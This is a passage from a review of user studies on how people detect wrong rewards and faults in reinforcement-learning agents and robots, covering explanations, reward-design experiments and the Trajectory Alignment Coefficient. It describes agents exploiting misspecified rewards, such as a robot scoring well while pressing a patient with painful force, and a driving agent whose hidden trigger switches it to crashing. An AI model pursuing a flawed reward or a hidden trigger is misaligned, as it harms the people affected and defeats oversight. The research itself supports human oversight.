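Without explanations, a typical person would do slightly worse than chance on misaligned routes, a pattern that resembles affirmation bias. They would be just as confident about those routes as about aligned ones. Explanations raised both confidence and accuracy.

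If a hit is a misaligned route that the person rejects, these percentages give a d′ of about 0.3 without explanations and 1.9 with them. So the explanations seem to have helped people tell good routes from bad, rather than just making them more suspicious. This estimate assumes that explanations helped equally with both kinds of route, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

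The explanations probably helped because they showed people alternative routes to score. People without explanations had to think of a better route themselves, which is much like the step at which many readers of formal specifications failed. But everyone in the study had passed a test on calculating the scores, and few robot owners could put a number on a near miss with a laptop. The planner also generates alternatives only for concerns its designer has listed, so this kind of explanation would leave out any concern the designer forgot, such as lava.

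### Noticing that an update made the agent worse

Someone who corrects a robot has to judge whether the correction worked. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this with 280 people recruited online. Their agent moved around a grid collecting coloured balls, and participants knew the scoring: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 for every step.

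In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. The system then offered an updated agent from a bank of six, choosing one that matched as many of the corrections as possible. Each of the six was trained with different reward weights for balls and lava, so a bad update was a reward fault that brought in an agent good at pursuing the wrong trade-offs. Many updates were improvements, so the study also included cases where the reward was sound. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent better or worse.

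Three groups watched the old and new agents side by side before accepting or rejecting the update. The groups differed in the board they saw:

- the board on which they had just given corrections
- a board drawn at random
- the board on which the two agents' scores differed most

A fourth group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically.

When an update failed to improve the agent's average score over 18 boards, people who had seen the high-contrast board chose the better agent 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who had seen the correction board. The high-contrast group also did slightly better when updates helped, so it wasn't just rejecting more of them. Its final agents averaged 9.77 points, against 8.11 for the group with automatic updates.

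Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume their feedback has helped, and that a clear contrast counteracts this tendency. The first claim is less secure than the second. Among the automatic updates, 74% improved the agent on the correction board but only 65% improved it overall, so some updates helped on the board people were watching and did harm elsewhere. A person who accepted one of these may have judged correctly from misleading evidence. The group that saw no demonstration had no choice to make, so the experiment didn't measure what people assume without evidence.

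The high-contrast board is also hard to find in practice, because the researchers needed the true reward to choose it. A robot could instead show the situation where the two policies behave most differently, but this study didn't test that.

Participants barely noticed the advantage of the better demonstrations. Average satisfaction was 4.98 with the correction board and 4.90 with the high-contrast board. Participants also rated the correction board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, which it did more directly.

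A bad goal can be hard to recognise even when an agent openly pursues it. Towers and colleagues showed people a video of a Ms. Pac-Man agent that had been rewarded for losing a life. Of their 100 answers, 45 were correct, 28 said the agent was after energy pills and ghosts, and 21 said it was trying to survive. With a saliency map, the most common answer was that it wanted to eat dots. The researchers didn't say which goal the agent ought to have, so participants were identifying its goal, not judging it. An owner who thought this agent was trying to survive would have no reason to look at its reward.

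### When the world has changed

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of agents that failed even though their reward was sound. The agents learned to make coffee in a simulated kitchen where nothing ever moved. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agents' policies were too rigid to cope with the change. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't guess the answer from common sense. Participants knew that the agent was supposed to make coffee and that it had gone wrong. They saw four agents, all of which had failed.

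The explanations came from a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers added a second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order to predict the state before an action. If a person expected a different action from the agent, the first network predicts its outcome, and the second uses that outcome to generate an earlier scene in which the agent would have chosen that action. For an agent that walks to an empty corner, the generated picture might show the stove still there.

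A control group of 33 people saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. Another 37 people also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants then described the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

| What had changed | Correct without pictures | Correct with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 3% | 27% |
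| An essential object had moved | 33% | 86% |
| An essential object was blocked | 27% | 62% |
| An essential object was missing | 42% | 84% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

The results supported all four of the researchers' hypotheses. People who saw the pictures recognised the causes of failure more accurately and reported more satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.034) and a lower workload on the NASA-TLX (p ≈ 0.0001). They spent about as long on each failure as the control group, 3.55 minutes compared with 3.68.

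The accuracy result is strong for a study of this size, since the difference was significant in every scenario. But part of the task was spotting differences between two kitchens, because the picture showed the one the agent expected next to the one it was in. The trust result is less clearly good, because the agents had just failed four times in a row and a good explanation of those failures should perhaps have made people warier. The questionnaire asked about "the tool", so some people may have been rating the explanations rather than the agent.

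This kind of explanation is also better suited to helping someone rearrange a kitchen than to helping them find a wrong reward. Singh and colleagues designed it for people who can't retrain an agent but can change its surroundings. The coffee robot gives the laptop no weight, so moving the laptop would never make it switch to path B. A picture of a scene in which the robot did take path B would have to show some other change, which might draw the owner's attention away from the laptop.

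### An agent that couldn't see its own ship

A fault in an agent's perception can be as hard to notice as a wrong reward. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) wanted a faulty agent that people couldn't identify by watching it play Space Invaders. Their earlier attempts were too easy to spot. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see the bullets sheltered behind the barriers. They finally trained an agent that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as a normal one.

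The 60 participants, none of them machine learning experts, played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one of the two had a sensor malfunction. Participants therefore knew the aim of the game and the type of fault. The other agent worked normally and served as a control. Participants said which agent they thought was faulty, studied explanations of 20 moments of play, and answered again.

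Each explanation placed a screenshot beside a similar scene in which the agent would have acted differently. For half the participants, a neural network generated the second scene by changing the first as little as possible. The other half saw the closest match from 25 million real frames.

| Second scene | Right agent before | Right agent after | Exact fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
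| Real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had identified the exact fault from the videos. The generated scenes worked because they never moved the faulty agent's ship, so people could notice over several examples that its position made no difference. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) presents a later method. In its sample images, neither that method nor the earlier one moves the faulty agent's ship, though both sometimes change the normal agent's ship.

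The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once. In some, the ship had moved, which hid the fault. The fall from 63% to 47% wasn't significant, but these explanations didn't help people pick the faulty agent. In a separate test, 30 people rated the generated scenes less realistic on average than real ones (4.00 against 4.97 out of 6), so a small, clear change seems to have mattered more than perfect realism.

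Participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty, so they couldn't approve both. They could compare explanations of the two agents. They also saw a chart of their own answers about what each agent was paying attention to, and several found the chart useful. An owner with only one robot has no normal robot to compare it with.

### Letting people ask for evidence

In the studies so far, an algorithm or the researchers decided what people saw. ASQ-IT, the query tool in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, lets people choose the clips themselves. They use drop-down menus to describe a situation, such as a car starting in one lane and ending in another, and the tool finds clips that match.

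*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) used simulated cars that drove normally until a trigger event, such as being in a particular lane beside another car. A second policy then took over, which in one case tried to crash into other cars. The fault was this hidden switch in the policy, although the second policy also had a bad aim. Every agent in the study was faulty. In the main task, the researchers told participants that the car would start trying to crash and asked them to find the trigger.

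Eight participants used the query tool, and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. All 13 had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Six of the eight query users revised their first guess after running queries, and four of those six improved it. Only one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users revised a guess, and her answer got worse. Three of the five had considered the right trigger but replaced it with a vaguer one, and participants complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to test their ideas.

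The sample is so small that these counts are only suggestive. They fit the idea that queries are good for testing a suspicion, which is easier when a researcher has just described the fault.

### A procedure for looking

How much an explanation helps may depend partly on how people review it. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) adapts a debriefing method that the US Army developed for training. A facilitator first describes the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the reviewer then considers what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it.

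In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the AAR/AI method on 65 people who knew strategy games but had never studied AI. Everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram showing the moves the agent had considered, the states it predicted would follow, and its estimated chances of winning. The 33 people in the AAR/AI group also had to explain each decision, suggest changes, and finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

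The diagrams contained ten known errors, all in the agent's predictions, not its reward. Five were in its forecasts of the next state and five in its estimates of who would win. In one forecast, the agent expected two new soldiers from a building that could produce only one per round. Most of the errors arose naturally in training, though the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to see. The study had no sound agent for comparison, and participants knew from the start that the agent was trying to win and would lose.

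| | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

The AAR/AI group reported about seven more problems per person and found the equivalent of one and a half more errors. The extra reports were therefore at least as accurate as the rest, so the procedure did more than increase the number of reports. The procedure took longer, but workload ratings didn't differ significantly. Even this group missed over three quarters of the errors in a two-hour session.

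The scoring could also have missed good objections. The researchers told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," but gave credit only for the ten errors on their list. Someone who objected that the agent gave too much weight to one part of the battlefield would have received no credit, even though people should raise that kind of objection when a reward is wrong.

Khanna and colleagues tested the questions, the fixed order and the labels together, so it isn't clear which of the three helped. People who labelled problems with concepts from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to find more errors (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54). The labels may have helped them see patterns, or people who understood the game better may have written better labels.

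## How reward designers judge rewards

Participants in those experiments reviewed agents that someone else had built. People who write rewards themselves and know reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error to collect reward) can also miss mistakes. They usually check a reward by training an agent on it, looking at how well the agent does, and editing the reward. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward by this kind of trial and error. When Booth and colleagues watched experts do this, about half ended up with a reward that was wrong.

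### The Hungry-Thirsty task

The 30 participants came from four US research universities, and most were PhD students. They designed a reward for an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be hungry on as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and once thirsty, it stays thirsty until it drinks.

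The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the task's own score and two of the rewards that participants submitted.

| | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Not hungry, thirsty | Not hungry, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

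The reward in the first row only counts the steps without hunger. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote a more complex reward. They had an hour, had to train at least three agents, and could win a bonus if their final choice of reward, algorithm and settings performed well.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the real task. They repeated this for all 12 ways of placing the food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 participants (53%) submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts. Poor training can't explain these failures, because the policies were calculated directly from the rewards.

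The non-experts who wrote tables of scores for Rani and colleagues failed about as often as experts did, though on different tasks. Expertise also did little to prevent failures with formal logic.

### Scoring states one at a time

The participants thought aloud, so the researchers could see how they chose their reward values. Most (83%) ranked the four states by how good each one seemed. Participant 25 gave the best state 1 and the worst −1, and reasoned that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. Under the resulting reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

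A rough calculation with participant 23's reward shows why adding up the rewards from each step matters. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. An agent that leaves the water becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, so suppose it sets off for the food and becomes thirsty after exactly ten. It earns 0.5 for each step on the way, 1 for each step spent eating, and −0.05 for each step back. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be as few as 3 steps from the water or as many as 9.

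| Distance to food | Steps out, eating, back | Total for the trip | Total for drinking instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 7, 3 | 8.35 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 9, 1, 9 | 5.05 | 9.5 |

When the food is close, the trip earns more and the agent behaves as intended, but when it is far away, the agent earns more by never eating. This matches Booth and colleagues' finding that this reward was valid for neighbouring corners and invalid for opposite ones.

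Participant 23 was one of the few who noticed that if being hungry but not thirsty earned a positive reward, the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. The reward that Participant 23 submitted still had a positive value for that state. Participants also answered questions after submitting, so Participant 23 may have noticed the problem too late to change the reward.

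Drinking is only a means to eating, but these rewards give points for it as if it were a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to very poor behaviour. Rewarding an intermediate step isn't always harmful, though. The best reward that earlier researchers had found for a version of Hungry-Thirsty gives −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. The agent gains a little by drinking, but it still loses points if it stays at the water.

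### Why a successful agent can hide a wrong reward

Participants could miss these mistakes during trial and error, even though an agent that never eats scores zero, because the software drew a new layout each time they trained an agent. Only four of the 12 layouts put the food and water in opposite corners, so about 30% of people who train three agents won't see such a layout. They could watch three successful agents and reasonably conclude that the reward works. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (Booth, 2024) describes methods that search for environments in which a system behaves in a particular way, which could help a designer find the layouts that expose a mistake.

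An agent may score poorly because of a bad reward or bad training, so *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically Ranked Policy Alignment* objects to judging a reward by the agent trained on it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty and ranked the rewards by the agents' success. When they changed only the learning rate or the discount factor, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12). Designers may therefore reject a good reward because one agent trained on it did poorly.

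Many participants seem to have discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. The researchers looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. They used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward these people had tried. In 15 of the 22 cases (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. With the DDQN algorithm, for example, a reward that participant 20 had discarded led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training, compared with about 1,000 for the one they submitted.

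Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the designer fitted the reward to one algorithm or its settings. Their test is strict, however, because a submitted reward had to succeed under all three algorithms, while participants only had to make one combination work.

A high score can also mislead when it leaves something out. Language models now write many rewards, using the same cycle of proposing a reward, training an agent and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design (2026)* compares such methods on simulated robots and includes a small check in which two of its researchers rated videos of the robots. Their ratings of whether a robot had done its task agreed well with the benchmark's scores for simple manipulation, such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). One robot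 scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Watching a video may not reveal this problem either, because force is hard to see.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A designer can also check a reward against a person's judgements without training an agent. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani et al. (2024) proposed in *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, compares two rankings of the same trajectories. The first is a person's order of preference, and the second puts the trajectories in order of their total reward. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

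(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 3 and trajectory 2 to trajectory 3, and hasn't compared 1 with 2. The reward also gives 1 a higher total than 3, but it gives 3 a higher total than 2. One pair agrees and one disagrees, so the score is

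(1 − 1) / √(2 × 2) = 0

If the reward had given 2 and 3 the same total, the score would be 1/√(2 × 1) ≈ 0.71, so a tie lowers the score less than a reversal does.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Comparing the two rankings reveals a mistake that is easy to miss when looking at the three numbers separately.

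### Choosing between two rewards

The same paper reports a test of the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Participants first saw 12 trajectories that a "domain expert" had ranked. In each round, they chose which of two rewards better matched the expert's preferences. Everyone did four rounds in each of three conditions: with the rewards alone, with each reward's coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of where the two rankings differed.

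| | Rewards only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Both improvements were significant. The paper describes the first as a 41% relative increase in successful choices, which is 28 percentage points with the coefficient alone and 30 with both the coefficient and the plot. It says workload was 1.5 times lower, although the averages in its table give a ratio of 1.6 or 1.7. Participants took longest with the rewards alone, but the differences were not significant, and the measured times didn't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

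The paper also reports that 82% of participants preferred having the coefficient to seeing rewards alone. This figure comes from a vote on which of three conditions gave the most useful information. Nine of the 11 participants chose one of the two conditions that included the coefficient, but random votes would have produced 67%. The result was stronger when participants chose the condition that made the decision easiest, as all 11 picked one of those two.

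When they saw only the rewards, without the coefficient, six of the 11 practitioners did no better than guessing, even though the two rewards in most pairs led to very different results. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while agents trained on the better one averaged about 30 to 52. In all 11 of these pairs, the worse reward had a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty and the better one did not, so a participant who knew to check that number would have got all of them right. In one pair, that number was the only difference between the rewards, at 0 in the better one and 1.5 in the worse.

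It is less surprising that the coefficient helped. The researchers produced the expert ranking of trajectories from the task's true score, not from a person's judgment, and they used the same score to decide which reward was better. Participants could therefore do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, without understanding either reward. The study shows that practitioners will use a reliable score when they have one, but not that they became better at seeing what was wrong with a reward.

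### Tuning eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners a harder and more realistic job. They set the weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The eight weights covered things such as distance from the landing pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. This time one of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs.

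The researchers randomly assigned five people to a control group and six to a group that saw the coefficient after each change to the weights. Both groups could change the weights as often as they liked and see the total reward each clip would get. The researchers then trained agents on everyone's final reward and tested each person's agents on 125 landings.

The average success rate was 0.63 with the coefficient and 0.20 without it (U = 24.5, p = 0.042). Workload was also lower with the coefficient, at 2.81 out of 7 compared with 4.07 (p = 0.018). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test of the success rates would give a p-value of about 0.08, so this is suggestive evidence from a very small study. The averages also depend on a few people, as the individual results show.

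| Group | Coefficient of final reward | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.68 | 0 |
| Control | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0 |
| With coefficient | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| With coefficient | 0.76 | 1 |
| With coefficient | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| With coefficient | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| With coefficient | 0.62 | 1 |
| With coefficient | 0.42 | 0 |

Four of the five people in the control group produced a reward whose agents never landed on the pad, so the group's average comes entirely from the fifth. People who could see the coefficient mostly reached higher values of it, so they were probably using it. But it didn't save them much work, since they changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with about 50 in the control group.

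### What the coefficient leaves out

The table also shows that a higher coefficient doesn't guarantee a better reward. The control participant who reached 0.68 had agents that never landed on the pad, while a participant in the other group reached only 0.62 but had agents that always did. Their rewards had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. The first penalised tilting more heavily and was the only one to penalise engine use, while the second gave a small bonus for speeding up. One or more of these differences presumably mattered, but a designer can't tell from a score of 0.68 which weight to change. Muslimani and colleagues leave it to future work to trace a low score to particular parts of a reward. The plot in the earlier study helped a little by showing which trajectories were out of order, but participants still had to work out why.

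One problem is that the coefficient counts every pair equally, while an agent aims for the highest score. Suppose a reward ranks 12 trajectories just as a person would, except that it puts the most disastrous one first instead of last. Eleven of the 66 pairs are then in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (55 − 11)/66 ≈ 0.67, even though an agent choosing among the 12 would pick the most disastrous trajectory.

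The score also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. The 2025 study computed the coefficient for 54 rewards from sets of different sizes and compared the results with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.99 with 500. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) computed the coefficient from 500 trajectories, but a known reward supplied the correct ranking, which a person would otherwise have had to produce by putting 500 videos in order.

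The variety of trajectories matters as well as the number. The 2025 paper recommends ranking trajectories that show clearly different behavior, because a set that covers only some of what the agent might do can miss reward errors in the rest. For example, the coffee robot's reward could score a perfect 1 if the cup passed the laptop at the same distance in every video.

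## Using explanations to correct a learned reward

A low alignment score doesn't show a designer which weight is wrong. A robot that learns its reward from demonstrations can help find the error, because the demonstrations give some evidence of which features the person neglected. The robot names a feature it is unsure about, and the person shows it how to handle that feature, without having to inspect the reward or think of the missing feature unprompted.

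Merker and colleagues have tested this division of labour in two studies. In the first, reported in May 2026, people corrected a real robot arm with new demonstrations. In the second, reported in October 2026, people chose between pairs of paths on a screen.

### How the robot finds the gap

The May method searches for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. For example, distance from the laptop varies a lot when the person is concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

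Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs a baseline for each one. Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators for every possible combination of features, with each demonstrator attending to one combination and ignoring the other features. This gave them two reference distributions for how much each feature varies, one for when a demonstrator attends to it and one for when they don't.

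The robot then considers every set of features that the person might have neglected, and gives each set H a probability:

P(H | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(H) · P(σ₁² | o₁) · … · P(σₖ² | oₖ)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of feature i across the demonstrations, and oᵢ is 0 if H includes that feature and 1 if it doesn't. P(H) is the prior probability of H, and the other factors come from the reference distributions. The robot selects the most probable set.

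In an invented example with three features, the observed variances might have these likelihoods:

| | If the person attended to it | If the person neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Closeness to table | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The set with only the laptop scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. The set with the laptop and the table scores 0.112, and the empty set, which means the person neglected nothing, scores 0.048. If all eight sets were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is 58%.

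A feature can also vary because nobody cares about it. To avoid pointless questions about forks and apples, the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether a typical person would expect trouble if the robot ignored each feature. The robot drops any feature for which the answer is no, so it never asks about an unusual preference, such as an owner's wish to keep coffee away from one bowl.

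Next, the robot inserts the selected feature into a sentence template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person then gives new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

Finally, the robot learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but assumes that the person attended to different things in each. For the old demonstrations, the robot sets a low attention value β for the laptop and a high one for everything else. For the new ones, it does the reverse. Without this reweighting, if someone concentrated on the laptop and let the cup tilt a little, the robot could take that to mean tilting is fine.

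With simulated people, this method recovered better rewards than asking about randomly chosen features. It helped least when the demonstrator had neglected closeness to the table, because paths that did well on the other features often did well on that one too.

### The study on a real arm

In the user study, 12 people taught a Franka robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by guiding it with their hands. Each person worked under three conditions, in which the robot either only asked for demonstrations, first carried the mug according to its current reward, or named the feature it was unsure about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations to fix a reward that neglected distance from a person and three to fix one that neglected distance from the laptop.

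Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it rated highest, on a scale where the best and worst available trajectories are 1 point apart.

| | Change in score | Workload (NASA-TLX) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than each of the other two (p < 0.001). The gain was small, about 2% of the scale, but in the other conditions the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse.

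Most of this advantage came from the reweighting. The robot reweighted the demonstrations only in the explanation condition, because that was the only condition in which it had told people what to focus on. Without the reweighting, demonstrations given after an explanation changed the score by −0.017, about as bad as no guidance. With reweighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant, though explanations still did slightly better.

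The robot could skip the explanation and reweight anyway. That might have worked fairly well here, but the robot would be relying on a guess about what people had attended to, and participants' reports show that this guess is risky. After an explanation, they said they had emphasised the neglected feature, alone or with others, in 23 of 24 tasks. After watching the robot instead, they said they had emphasised only other features in 9 of 24. They often misjudged what was wrong even though they had just been reminded of everything the robot was supposed to do and had seen it move under the faulty reward. They saw only one trajectory each time, so watching for longer might have helped.

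The explanation also changed the demonstrations, though not quite as intended. People became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named, which suggests they were concentrating on the named one. But on average they kept the mug barely farther from the laptop (0.380 with an explanation and 0.378 without guidance, where higher is farther). Some took the explanation as a request to keep the mug as far away as possible, while others thought they should demonstrate a safe working distance and moved it closer. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

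Workload didn't differ significantly between conditions, perhaps because people had to push the same arm along similar paths each time. Some participants preferred watching the robot, saying it gave them a concrete path that they could correct, while others preferred the explanation, saying it let them work on one thing at a time.

Two conditions made the task easier than it would be at home. The explanation always named the right feature, because the researchers supplied it instead of relying on the robot's own diagnosis. Participants also knew all four objectives from the start. It may also matter that the original demonstrations were a fixed set, so participants weren't filling gaps in their own teaching. An owner who neglected the laptop because they had never thought about it might not know what to demonstrate when the robot asks.

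### Asking people to choose instead

Asking for new demonstrations relies on a person who has already had trouble showing everything at once. In the October study, Merker and colleagues instead had the robot generate two paths and asked the person to pick the better one. They used the robot's diagnosis in two ways.

The first was an informed prior, a corrected set of starting beliefs about the weights. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the two paths in the question usually differ on those.

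The second was an explanation that names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it. In the coffee robot example, an owner who considers every feature will choose path B only if they give the laptop a weight above 0.2, but an owner who looks only at the laptop will choose path B for any weight above 0. The robot therefore treats an answer that follows an explanation as evidence about the named feature alone.

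Another 12 people each tried all four combinations of prior (ordinary or informed) and explanation (with or without). In each combination, they answered ten questions about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person. The researchers tested six hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| H1: The informed prior improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
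| H2: Explanations improve the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| H3: Explanations make the questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| H4: Explanations make the purpose of the questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| H5: Explanations help people feel they can express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
| H6: People prefer to have explanations | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

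The prior and the explanation were about equally helpful alone, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The lack of support for H5 and H6 is not strong evidence of no effect. For H5, the questionnaire measured self-expression rather indirectly, through whether the questions covered important parts of the task and whether any were wasted. For H6, both conditions with explanations had better average ranks than both conditions without them, but 12 people are too few to confirm a moderate preference.

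The H2 result has the same complication as the May result. Adding the explanation changed what people attended to, how the robot interpreted their answers, and which questions it chose to ask. The October paper does not separate these effects. Researchers could separate them by showing people the explanation while the robot learned in the ordinary way.

The benefit may also fade with more questions. In simulations where the demonstrator had neglected one feature, explanations improved the learned reward at first, but it later got worse. Answers about the laptop alone can't teach the robot how to trade off the laptop against a level cup, and as the reward weight on the laptop grew, the weights on the well-learned features shrank. The user study stopped at ten questions. Merker and colleagues suggest gradually widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected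 feature, but they haven't tested this.

Both studies found that people can give a robot more useful information when it names the right feature, at least if the robot accounts for their narrower focus. Neither found that people clearly prefer this. In the October study, one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. In the May study, one participant said that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it.

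Explanations reduced workload from about 25 to 17 in the October study (p = 0.002), but the May study found no significant reduction. The physical work of moving the robot arm could have masked a similar benefit in May. When Merker and colleagues compared the explanation conditions across the two studies, physical demand averaged 31.7 for guiding the arm and 3.8 for answering questions. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but the two groups were small and made up of different people.

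### Correcting the explanation itself

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose having the agent explain its reward and a tester judge whether the explanation is right. They give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to stop for people walking dogs but has never encountered a dog alone. The car behaves faultlessly in familiar scenes, but if it breaks down its reward for one of those scenes by feature, the tester can see that the dogs themselves add little to the reward and predict that the car may not stop for a stray.

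If the tester rejects an explanation, the agent offers one from another reward that also fits its data. The tester picks the better of the two, and the agent rules out rewards whose explanations are closer to the worse one. For a linear reward and randomly generated explanations, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so the number of choices needed to rule out a fraction x of them is

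log₂(1 / (1 − x))

Ruling out 99% would take seven choices. But real explanations aren't random. The experiments used 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks, which is a lot to ask of a person.

Mahmud and colleagues simulated the tester's feedback in five simple domains, and no people took part in the experiments. This feedback was always accurate. The table shows the average reward that agents earned in two of the domains when the tester chose between explanations.

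| | Avoiding lava | Stopping for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | −7.72 | −4.19 |
| Explanations with signed weights | −2.50 | −2.01 |
| Explanations without signs | −5.50 | −15.6 |
| Best possible | −2.50 | −2.00 |

Signed weights show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward. Without the signs, the tester could see that dogs mattered but not whether the reward favored stopping for them. Correcting the reward with these unsigned explanations made the car perform much worse than using no explanations.

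In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a 2024 follow-up, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe this kind of check as simple and effective for non-experts, but they have yet to show that it is. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers approved about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. A tester who approves a wrong explanation here would confirm the faulty reward. The follow-up leaves guarantees that allow for an inaccurate tester to future work.

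### When the gap is in the person's reward

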